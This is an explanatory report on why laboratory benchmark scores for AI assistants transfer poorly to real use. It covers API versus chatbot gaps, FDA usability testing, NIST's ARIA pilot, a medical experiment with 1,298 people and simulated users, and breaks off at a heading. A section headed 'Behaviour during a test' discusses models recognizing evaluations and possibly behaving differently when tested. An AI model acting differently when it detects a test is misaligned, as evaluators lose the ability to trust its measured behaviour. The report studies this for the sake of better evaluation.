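Researchers usually run benchmarks through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests directly to a model. Most people use a chatbot on a website or in an app, where the provider may add hidden instructions, filters and tools. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference this makes.

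They compared seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families on nine benchmarks covering general ability, social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Between March and May 2026, they put identical questions to each chatbot through its web interface and to the closest matching model through its API, five times each. They used new accounts with chat history and memory off, opened a fresh browser for every question, sent matching requests within seconds of each other, and scored both sets of answers the same way.

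All seven systems were more accurate through the API than through the chatbot interface, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking. A gap of 4.6 points is about as large as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both were tested through the API. On individual benchmarks the gap varied widely, and the chatbot sometimes did better. The largest gap, 28.4 points, was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the sycophancy test, which checks whether a model sides with a person describing a quarrel even after the researchers have reversed who was in the wrong. The chatbots were also slightly less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the interface.

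The systems also ranked differently through the API than in the chatbot. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from 12% to 63%. A buyer can therefore put some trust in a large lead on an API benchmark, but little in a lead of a point or two. On the social-bias test, for example, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chatbot (90.8% to 93.9%).

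The researchers then tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. They added approximate versions of the hidden instructions, based on publicly circulating texts. This brought consistency close to the chatbots' level but barely changed the accuracy gap, which went from 6.5 points to 6.4, counting gaps in either direction. Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one case.

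Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the API and the chatbot used the same version of each model, so part of the gap may come from the models themselves. The causes are therefore uncertain, but the API score overstates the chatbot's results either way. The study used standard benchmark questions, one subscription tier per provider and no real conversations, so the 3.4-point gap may not apply to other products or to ordinary use.

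The defence is to test the product itself. A company buying a billing assistant can run its cases through the same chat window that customers will see, with the same instructions, account summaries and filters. This is slower. Wang and colleagues asked at most 150 questions every three hours, and at that rate five runs of 400 cases would take 40 hours. A provider's terms of service may also forbid automated use of its website, although a corporate buyer can ask for test access in the contract. The company would have to repeat the test when the product changes. Chen and colleagues, cited by Zhao, found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

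### Behaviour during a test

For a laboratory score to carry over to use, the system must also treat a test case as it would treat the same message from a customer. An ordinary program will do so unless somebody has written it to detect tests. A language model can respond to cues in the text, such as a scenario that looks artificial, and newer models more often show signs of recognizing an evaluation. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often showed such signs. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) describes more of them in GPT-6.2 Astra.

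These signs do not establish that a model's behaviour changes, or in which direction. There is little reason to expect a model to explain late fees more accurately because a question looks like a test. The worry is greater for tests of misconduct. A tester might pose as a customer's former husband and press the assistant for her new address. If the model recognizes the trap, it may refuse more firmly than it would with the real man. OpenAI cautioned in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

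Testers can make their cases more realistic, for instance by replacing invented messages with real customers' messages (with their permission). This should reduce the problem, but it is hard to know by how much, because a model could recognize a test without any sign of it in the output. Testers can partly check this by comparing results on laboratory cases with results on live cases of the same type, which requires some use in the field.

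### From a right answer to a right action

Even a correct reply is only useful if the customer acts on it. In the case of the billing assistant, a customer has to supply the relevant facts, receive a right answer and then do the right thing, such as paying the corrected amount or sending in a receipt. Roughly:

P(problem solved) = P(customer gives the facts) × P(right answer, given the facts) × P(right action, given the answer)

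With invented probabilities of 90%, 97% and 85%, the assistant solves about 74% of problems, although a laboratory test that supplied all the facts would score it at 97%. Raising the laboratory score to 100% would increase the share of problems solved to only 76.5%, while raising the share of customers who act correctly from 85% to 95% would increase it to about 83%. The formula is a simplification, since some customers will sort out their bill despite a wrong answer.

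Better models may improve all three probabilities by asking for missing facts and explaining themselves more clearly, so the gap may shrink as models improve. Graders in a laboratory could also score replies for clarity, but they would be predicting what readers will understand, and graders tend to know more about the subject than readers do. Better models may also make it harder for people to notice mistakes. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions were right more often than earlier ones but also gave more plausible wrong answers, and people overlooked some of the errors. Measuring the size of the effect for a given system requires experiments with people.

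### Which gaps need users

A laboratory can close the gap between the model and the product without users by testing the product itself. It can measure how often the product fails on each kind and wording of request, but it needs users, or records of what they did, to learn how common each one is. It can make tests harder for the model to recognize as tests, though only live cases can show whether that was enough. It cannot directly observe what customers do with an answer. For a company with a limited budget, this suggests fixing the laboratory test first, since an assistant that fails on realistic written cases in the real chat window is unlikely to do better with customers. The money for work with users is then best spent on studying which facts they leave out and what they do with the replies.

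### What laboratories do better

Field studies are a poor way to learn about rare and dangerous cases. In the imaginary profile of the billing assistant, about 0.6% of conversations (0.20 × 0.38 × 0.08) involve a customer in arrears who faces a deadline and whose account summary is missing a recent payment. A month with 2,000 conversations would include about 12 of these, and each wrong answer could cause a customer to lose service. A tester can write 300 such cases, and the assistant can get them wrong without hurting anyone.

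Deliberate attacks also call for laboratory work. The failure formula assumes that requests arrive with stable probabilities, but an attacker looks for whatever works and changes tactics when the company responds. As Zhao notes, a low average failure rate does not show that a system is secure, and specialists trying to break it will provide better evidence than a representative sample of customers.

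Laboratories are also better at comparing versions, because every version can face the same cases. Suppose the company replaces its assistant in April, and customers bring fewer complicated disputes that month, so the mix shifts from 40/35/25 to 55/30/15. Even if the new assistant has the same failure rate as the old one on each type of case, the overall rate will fall from 7.15% to 5.05%, and the company may wrongly conclude that the new assistant is better.

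Finally, laboratory tests are cheap, and researchers keep making them cheaper. Wang and colleagues replaced six benchmarks totaling 28,659 questions with 858 questions that other researchers had picked as the most informative. A company can test its assistant on 400 written disputes overnight after every update, whereas recruiting 400 customers with real disputes could take weeks, and by then the company may have updated the assistant again.

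## Scripted test sessions with recruited users

A company can learn a good deal about which facts people forget to mention and how they misread replies by closely watching a few dozen customers, without needing 400. In a scripted session, a tester recruits people from the intended user groups, chooses the situation and tasks, and observes them as they work with the system. Participants choose their own words and decide when they are done.

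Medicine has some of the most detailed public rules for such sessions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls them human factors validation testing and recommends them to manufacturers when a user's mistake with a device could cause serious harm. The method below comes from the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which is not legally binding. The FDA published the current edition in August 2026. It leaves the expectations for validation testing essentially unchanged, according to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL. Another consultancy, Research Collective, lists the changes as updated definitions, a revised section on documentation and the removal of a model report.

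### How to run a session

The FDA builds the test around critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if a user did them wrong or skipped them. Participants must do all of these tasks on the final version of the interface, in conditions realistic enough to represent actual use. For the billing assistant, a critical task might be finding out how much to pay to avoid disconnection.

The FDA asks for at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. Groups are distinct if their traits would probably affect how they use the device or if they do different tasks with it, so doctors and patients count separately, as do adults and children. If an illness limits what people can do, the test should include people with those limits, such as people with eyesight damaged by diabetes in a test of a blood glucose meter. The manufacturer's employees should not take part, and participants should live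 in the United States, because language, units of measurement and medical practice differ elsewhere.

The billing assistant's profile has four user groups, which would mean 60 sessions. The tester should ask whether those groups behave differently in a chat window. A son who handles his mother's account has a different task from other customers, and a customer in arrears may be reluctant to explain their situation. New customers and regular payers may use the assistant in much the same way. Merging those two groups would save 15 sessions, which the tester could use for customers who write in another language.

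The tester next writes scenarios that put the tasks in the order users would meet them, and defines success for each task before the first session. The FDA wants testers to include rare scenarios if a mistake in them could do serious harm. It also wants the test room to reproduce any condition that might affect the user, such as dim light, several alarms at once or interruptions. A session with the billing assistant might take place on a phone, over a slow connection, with a payment deadline an hour away.

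A careless script can tell participants what to type. If it spells out every date in a billing dispute, the participant will probably type them all, and the tester will not find out which ones people leave out. It is better to give the participant a bill and a bank statement and ask her to sort out anything that looks wrong.

After that, the tester keeps quiet. Usability testers often ask people to think aloud, and FDA accepts this while the design is still changing, but not in validation testing, because people do not normally talk through their actions. Participants may consult the manual if real users would have one, but nobody tells them to. They may call a helpline if the person answering is outside the room and does not guide them through the test. Participants get only the training that real users would get, then wait at least an hour, and sometimes days, before the test, because people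 forget what they have learned.

The observer records use errors, repeated attempts, signs of confusion, and what FDA calls "close calls", in which a participant makes a mistake that could cause harm but notices in time. The observer judges whether the participant completed a critical task and does not rely on the participant's opinion. Some tasks consist of understanding something, which nobody can observe, so the tester asks open, neutral questions, such as "What do you owe now, and when is it due?" rather than "Did you understand that we cancelled the fee?"

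An interview follows the last scenario. It covers the device as a whole, then every error and close call the observer saw. Participants may not have noticed their mistakes. More often, FDA observes, they make no critical mistake but point out something confusing that could have caused one. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. They say the options on the screen confused them, and two others who made no error say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody makes the mistake.

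This combines fault-finding with acceptance testing. The results should show no errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent, though FDA sets no numerical pass mark. A manufacturer cannot meet this standard by promising to fix the flaw in the next version, or by adding instructions or training without evidence that they work. Some errors are acceptable. For example, people may read the warning but skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger because that is their habit. A redesign would probably not change the habit, and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk.

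### AI-enabled devices

An observer can usually tell whether an infusion pump has delivered the right dose, but a wrong answer from an AI system may look right to its user. In draft guidance from January 2025, FDA warned that AI-enabled devices are prone to errors of use and interpretation because people may be unable to check the devices' recommendations easily. It expects more difficulty when users have little training in interpreting a model's output, must act urgently, or work with a model that changes through updates. A manufacturer that relies on information, such as an on-screen warning, to control a risk should show that users can find and apply it. For more complex devices, FDA suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the output and what they then did.

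The guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA has made finalizing it a priority for fiscal year 2027, along with drafting advice on generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes no policy changes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the FDA paper's five possible ways of confirming benchmark results, one of which uses trained actors as patients. Sessions with actors still test a device for doctors on real users, but when the device is for patients, the actors replace the users, so the sessions cannot show how a frightened person would describe chest pain.

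It is hard to test a final version of an AI assistant because the company may replace the underlying model every few months. FDA's public briefing *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (July 2026) gives the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm without changing the interface, it only has to send FDA a short justification and summary. If a manufacturer replaces an infusion pump's monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen, FDA expects a full report with a new validation study. These categories determine what a manufacturer submits, but it must still decide which tests to run.

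The distinction between algorithm and interface is much less clear for a chat assistant than for software whose interface is a set of screens. In 2016 the FDA defined the user interface to include all information that a device transmits, which arguably covers every sentence a language model writes. On that reading, a company that replaces the model has changed the interface even if the chat window looks the same, and it should repeat at least the sessions on critical tasks.

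### How many problems a few users will find

Suppose that a problem affects a proportion p of users. A participant picked at random will avoid it with probability 1 − p. If the participants are independent, all n of them will avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one runs into it is therefore:

P(problem appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Usability studies in the early 1990s found that a test user had, on average, about a 31% chance of encountering a given problem. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five users encounters it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, which is the origin of the popular advice that five users are enough. For a problem that affects 1% of users, the chance is only 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%, even with fifteen users.

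| Users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 30 participants | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 2,995 |

Fifteen participants give a 95% chance of seeing a problem only if it affects at least 18% of users.

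An average p can be misleading because problems differ so much. If half of a system's problems affect 61% of users and the other half affect 1%, the average is 31%. Five users will find 99% of the common problems and 5% of the rare ones, which is 52% overall, not the 84% expected if every problem affected 31% of users.

FDA bases its sample size on a 2003 experiment rather than the formula, because nobody knows p before the test and people differ in how likely they are to meet a problem. In the experiment, Faulkner had 60 people use the same software and then drew 100 samples of each size from the results. Samples of five users found 86% of the known problems on average, but the worst sample found only 55%. With 15 users, the average was 97% and the worst sample found 90%. Going from 15 to 30 users raised the average by only two points, to 99%.

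These percentages count only known problems. A problem that affects 1% of users has a 55% chance of not appearing among 60 people (0.99⁶⁰), in which case it is also missing from the total. Faulkner's result supports using 15 participants to find common problems, which is how FDA uses it, but it is not evidence about rare ones.

#### What this means for AI systems

A conventional interface confuses people in roughly the same place every time, but a language model may give 999 customers the right late-fee policy and make one up for the thousandth. At 2,000 disputes a month, that 0.1% failure rate would affect about two customers a month, and a round of 15 test sessions would have a 1.5% chance of revealing it.

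The observer must also recognize the failure. A participant who believes a wrong answer will look satisfied, and the observer may believe it too. If observers notice only half of the failures, the formula should use 5% for a problem that affects 10% of users, and the chance of finding it in 15 sessions falls from 79% to 54%. To catch missed failures, someone who knows the account and the policy should check every transcript afterwards.

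Staging rare situations helps much more when the tester knows which situations are dangerous. Suppose the assistant misleads 30% of customers in arrears who face a deadline and whose recent payment is missing from the account summary. These customers account for the 0.6% of conversations mentioned earlier. Fifteen sessions drawn in proportion to use would have less than a 3% chance of revealing the problem, while 15 sessions that all reproduce this situation would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁵). Staging does not help find failures whose triggers nobody has guessed, such as an odd turn of phrase.

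When a session reveals a failure, the tester can rerun the conversation a few hundred times in the laboratory to see how often the failure recurs. Sessions alone give only rough estimates of failure rates. If three of 15 participants receive wrong advice, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 48%. The FDA does not use its sessions to measure error rates, and showing that a failure rate is low takes far more cases.

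### The ARIA pilot

Few evaluators have put the same AI applications through laboratory tests and sessions with people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did so in a pilot called ARIA 0.1. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organizations submitted seven applications for three scenarios:

- TV Spoilers: the application discusses a television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information.
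- Meal Planner: the application suggests meals that respect the user's diet and preferences. It is a test of risks in personalization, such as harmful bias.
- Pathfinder: the application helps to plan a trip without inventing places or routes. It is a test of confident false statements.

NIST (2025) tested at three levels. In model testing, the evaluators sent each application a fixed list of prompts, with three for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. The Pathfinder list starts with a weekend trip by public transport from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore's Inner Harbor, then adds three friends, one of whom uses a wheelchair. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, either by releasing forbidden content or by withholding content it should have given.

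Field testing was closest to the sessions described above. Before each scenario, participants chatted with an application about any topic they liked. They then received a goal, such as planning a trip or a meal that fit their own dietary needs, and exchanged as many messages as they wanted. Afterwards they rated the answers on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and said whether they trusted the application and would take the trip or cook the meal. Participants used the applications in NIST's own test environment, so the pilot does not meet FDA's requirement to test the final interface.

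Seven annotators then judged 508 dialogues from the pilot. In the initial round of 741 judgments on whether an application had broken a rule, annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide 111 times (15%). A smaller, calibrated set contains 49 violations and 218 non-violations.

NIST combined the annotators' and testers' answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published them for one application in each scenario. The figures in brackets are recalculated from five annotator items that all three levels share.

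| Scenario | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 (0.72) | 2.88 (3.04) | 2.36 (2.13) |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 (2.29) | 3.55 (3.74) | 4.29 (2.88) |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 (6.30) | 3.39 (3.41) | 2.80 (2.84) |

Model testing gave the mildest result for Pathfinder and TV Spoilers and the harshest for Meal Planner. NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, since each had a different task. Comparing the levels for one application also needs care, because the model-testing score comes from annotators alone, while the other scores average the annotators' judgments with the testers' own ratings. The recalculated figures remove that difference, and model testing still ranks the same for all three applications.

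The Meal Planner prompts may explain the high score. The user requests hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, then for someone with a nut allergy, then says "the more raw, the better", then asks for a meal for a patient with coeliac disease, and finally asks whether there shouldn't be cheese. Few people planning their own dinner would make all these requests in one conversation. This is a reasonable way to look for faults, but the score may be a poor guide to how the planner handles ordinary dinners.

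Testers' ratings can add information about an application's usefulness, as they did for TV Spoilers. Field testers gave it the best possible score for not revealing spoilers and a good one for accuracy (1.67), but a poor 5.00 each for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. These ratings are consistent with an application that avoids spoilers by saying very little. However, the field-testing score of 4.29 depends on how NIST combined the answers. It matches a calculation that uses the median of the testers' five item scores. Using the mean would give about 3.46, slightly below the red-teaming score.

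Each application's overall score is the highest of its three level scores. This is cautious, because a bad result at one level cannot be averaged away, but it also means that one unrealistic set of prompts can determine the overall score, as may have happened with Meal Planner. After the testing, NIST chose which questions would count towards the score, which an acceptance test should settle beforehand. NIST also plans to add estimates of uncertainty, which are needed to tell whether a gap such as 2.88 to 2.36 is more than chance.

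The pilot is therefore good evidence that the kind of test can change the result and that laboratory tests are not always more lenient, but it is weak evidence of how large the differences are. It was also too small to detect rare failures reliably. Even if all 508 dialogues had been ordinary conversations with one application, the chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would have been about 40%.

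### Long-term use and real stakes

A participant uses the system for about an hour. FDA allows repeated use within a session if a device takes practice, but an hour of practice won't show the habits people form over months of use. A customer who has had twenty correct answers from the billing assistant may stop checking them, and another may learn to type "agent" to reach a human.

Participants also have no real stake in the outcome. Someone with an invented debt may mention a missed payment that a real customer would hide out of shame. She may accept a vague answer because it is not her money, or read more carefully than usual because someone is watching. These effects can bias the results in different directions, so the tester cannot simply adjust for them. Similarly, ARIA's field testers said how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked whether they did.

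For some devices, such as a home dialysis machine, the FDA recommends testing in actual use after simulated sessions have shown that the device is reasonably safe. Results from a conference room might not apply in someone's house. Even when testing in actual use, the FDA advises against relying only on what users report about their own behaviour.

Finally, a session cannot show whether anyone would choose to use the system, because the tester has already made that choice. A doctor recruited to try MYCIN would have had an available terminal and time set aside for the consultation, which he might not have had on the ward.

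## Experiments on set tasks, with real and with simulated users

Scripted sessions give only a rough idea of how often people go wrong with a system, and they do not show whether the same people would have done better without it. An experiment on set tasks can measure both. Researchers write the tasks, decide the right answers beforehand, recruit hundreds of people and assign them at random to work with or without the system. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if one group does clearly better, the system is the likely reason.

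### A medical experiment with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a health problem.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five responses: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might point to, and the researchers pooled their lists. Every scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to report.

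The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups had a chat window connected to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went directly to trusted sites such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a response and naming the medical conditions behind it. Each group gave 600 answers in total. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and collected 600 answers from it to the same questions.

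On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with a model (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the participants with a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

The gap was smaller for choosing the right response. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, while participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

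### Where the information was lost

The middle column below, based on the transcripts, gives the share of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one to a participant | Chose the right response when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

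Command R+ was the worst model at naming conditions on its own and the best in conversation, but the conversation scores have margins of error of about six points either way, which is too wide to put much weight on their ranking.

The first problem was that participants often gave the model incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 users began with only part of what the model needed. Seven of the 16 added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In a gallstones case, the user never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

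The models also made mistakes. In two conversations the model first answered correctly, then added wrong suggestions after the user gave more detail. Another reply recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Two users with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues call this an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would want to know that, so the model's main fault was not asking the first user about it.

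The second loss came after the models had replied. They mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of the final answers contained one, so at most half of the people shown a relevant condition wrote one down. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Some had steered the conversation with narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Two trusted the model because it seemed human or confident, and one held back information to test it.

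In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who used symptom apps and language models and found a similar division of labour. Users let the technology gather and analyse information, but they combined it and made the final decision themselves. In Bean's experiment, users most often failed to make use of a good suggestion at that last step.

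### Two laboratory substitutes

An experiment like this takes months, so developers would like a cheaper test that predicts its result. Bean and colleagues tried two.

They first scored the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. They then compared each model's exam accuracy with the results of the people who had used it, scenario by scenario. The exam score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons for choosing a response and in all 30 for naming conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The exam scores were also largely unrelated to how well people did.

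The second substitute replaced the participants with simulated users, programs that play the part of a person in a test. GPT-4o played every patient. The researchers told it to act as someone without medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It then consulted each of the three models about each scenario ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

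The simulated patients chose the right response 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. The simulated patients' choices also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did, while real participants given the same scenario disagreed with each other.

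The researchers then checked whether scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for real ones. If the simulation were accurate, real people would do ten points better on scenarios where simulated patients did ten points better, a slope of 1. For the choice of response, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which means no relation. These estimates are rough because there were ten scenarios per model, but even the upper ends of their ranges are well below 1. A company could not have used the simulation to identify which scenarios would cause people trouble.

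### Limits of the experiment

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so their results describe models that are now two years old. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but left open whether users would benefit.

The cases were invented, so participants had no more at stake than people in scripted sessions. A participant reading about a headache can answer questions about it only if the answers are in the text, but she has a tidy written description, which real patients lack. The scenarios covered only common conditions, and people may have recognized some of them without help.

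Participants earned £2.25 each, so some may have rushed. Low effort could explain part of the gap between a model alone and a person using it, but it is a poor explanation for the control group's advantage, because that group was paid the same.

The scoring may also have widened the gap. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and wrong conditions carried no penalty. This favored long lists, and people wrote short ones. A model answering directly may have listed more conditions, so the 94.9% probably overstates how much better it was at identifying the most likely explanation. But the same rule applied to all four groups of people, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

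### Newer models

Newer models do reasonably well on similar advice in laboratory tests without users. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison on respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of its 150 answers, compared with 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. On the 50 high-risk answers, the rates were higher, at 8%, 16% and 22%.

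In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models ask for information that users leave out. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message. In one, a patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal that the patient has diabetes and skipped an insulin injection, which suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In July 2026 they ran the cases on three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave advice on self-care or home management before the patient had answered any questions. None did so when instructed to ask first and advise afterwards. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. Four hand-picked cases, each run once per condition, cannot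 show how common the problem is.

*CARE-BENCH*, by Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), uses a larger sample of 500 cases, rebuilt from medical dialogues and consultations so that information arrives in stages. The researchers judged what each of 11 models told the patient to do at each stage. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so, although the models had been instructed to be brief, safe and focused on action. GPT-5.5 both drafted the cases and classified the replies, so the exact figure calls for some caution. Still, both studies suggest that the first of the two losses in Bean's experiment persists. *SymptomAI* (2026) tackled it by having the AI ask the questions.

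Experiments with medically trained users have had better results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of a rare blood vessel inflammation, 85.3% of the students with the model were right, and none of those without it were. Medical students know which findings matter and can recognize a plausible diagnosis, two skills that the public lacked.

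Professional training does not remove the risk of accepting a model's wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions on skin conditions. The researchers did not tell them that the model was wrong on some questions. The physicians became more accurate overall but also followed some of the wrong advice.

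Newer models answer well, and trained users benefit from them, but neither finding shows whether the gap has narrowed for the public. Finding out would take something close to a repeat of Bean's experiment with current models. One trial, whose registration Syfrah reproduces, compares laypeople using the Chinese model DeepSeek with others using a search engine. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios, which makes a direct repeat easy. Researchers should add some new ones, because the originals may be in current models' training data.

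### How simulated users work

Simulated users did poorly in Bean's study, but they remain attractive because they cost little and don't get tired. The tester writes a card that describes a person, their goal, the facts they know and some rules of behaviour. A language model reads the card and writes the first message. The system under test replies, and the two take turns until the simulated user is satisfied or gives up, or the conversation reaches a length limit. A fixed rule or another language model then scores the conversation.

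For the billing assistant, a card might describe a man who faces disconnection tomorrow, paid yesterday and has a photograph of the reminder. A company could simulate this conversation 500 times overnight. But the card gives the simulated customer all the relevant facts, already sorted, and he tends to state them, whereas a real customer has to work out for himself that yesterday's payment matters.

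### Simulated and real customers compared

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much simulated users differ from real people. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent can look things up and change bookings or orders, and it must follow the company's policies. A simulated customer normally makes the requests. After the conversation, an automatic check compares the company's database with the expected result and gives a score of 0 or 1.

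Zhou and colleagues kept the agent, GPT-5.2, and replaced the simulated customers with 451 people. These people played the customer in 165 tasks, following the same written instructions as the simulators, and then answered a survey. Each task went to three people, in three separate groups, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers. The human customers differed from the simulated ones in several ways:

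| Behaviour | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that change the approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

To combine such measures, the researchers scored how close each simulator came to the human figure. If M is the simulator's value and H the human value, the score is:

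2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H) × 100

GPT-4o scores 2 × 1.0 ÷ 30.0, or about 7 out of 100, for short messages and about 48 for politeness. The final index averages four behavioural scores with two others, which measure how closely the agent's success rates match those with human customers and how closely the simulator's ratings of the conversations match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

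The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers. Most general-purpose simulators gave a higher rate, up to 77.8%. A company that relied on the simulator with the highest rate would expect the agent to fail in 22.2% of tasks but would see it fail in 36.4%, about 1.6 times as many. Four models trained specially to imitate users gave success rates below the human one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in following complicated instructions, since these models did not behave much like people either.

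One simulator, GPT-4o, came close to matching human customers. The researchers compared success with simulated and human customers at each level of task difficulty. With GPT-4o as the customer, the average difference was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between one group of people and another. GPT-4o therefore predicted success at customer service fairly well, although it wrote almost nothing like a customer. In Bean's medical experiment, the same model, playing patients, predicted people's results badly. A simulator that works for one kind of task may not work for another.

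As a simulated user, GPT-5.1 also gave the agent much higher ratings than real customers did for human-likeness, and higher ratings for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower ratings for task completion. The automatic check often disagreed with customers too. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can be wrong, for instance when they are happy with a refund that the policy forbids, but the disagreement makes any success rate based on the check alone less reliable, including those above.

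The 451 people, paid volunteers in the United States, were also playing customers with invented orders. The study therefore measures how much simulators differ from human role players, and the difference from real customers could be larger.

#### Attempts to close the gap

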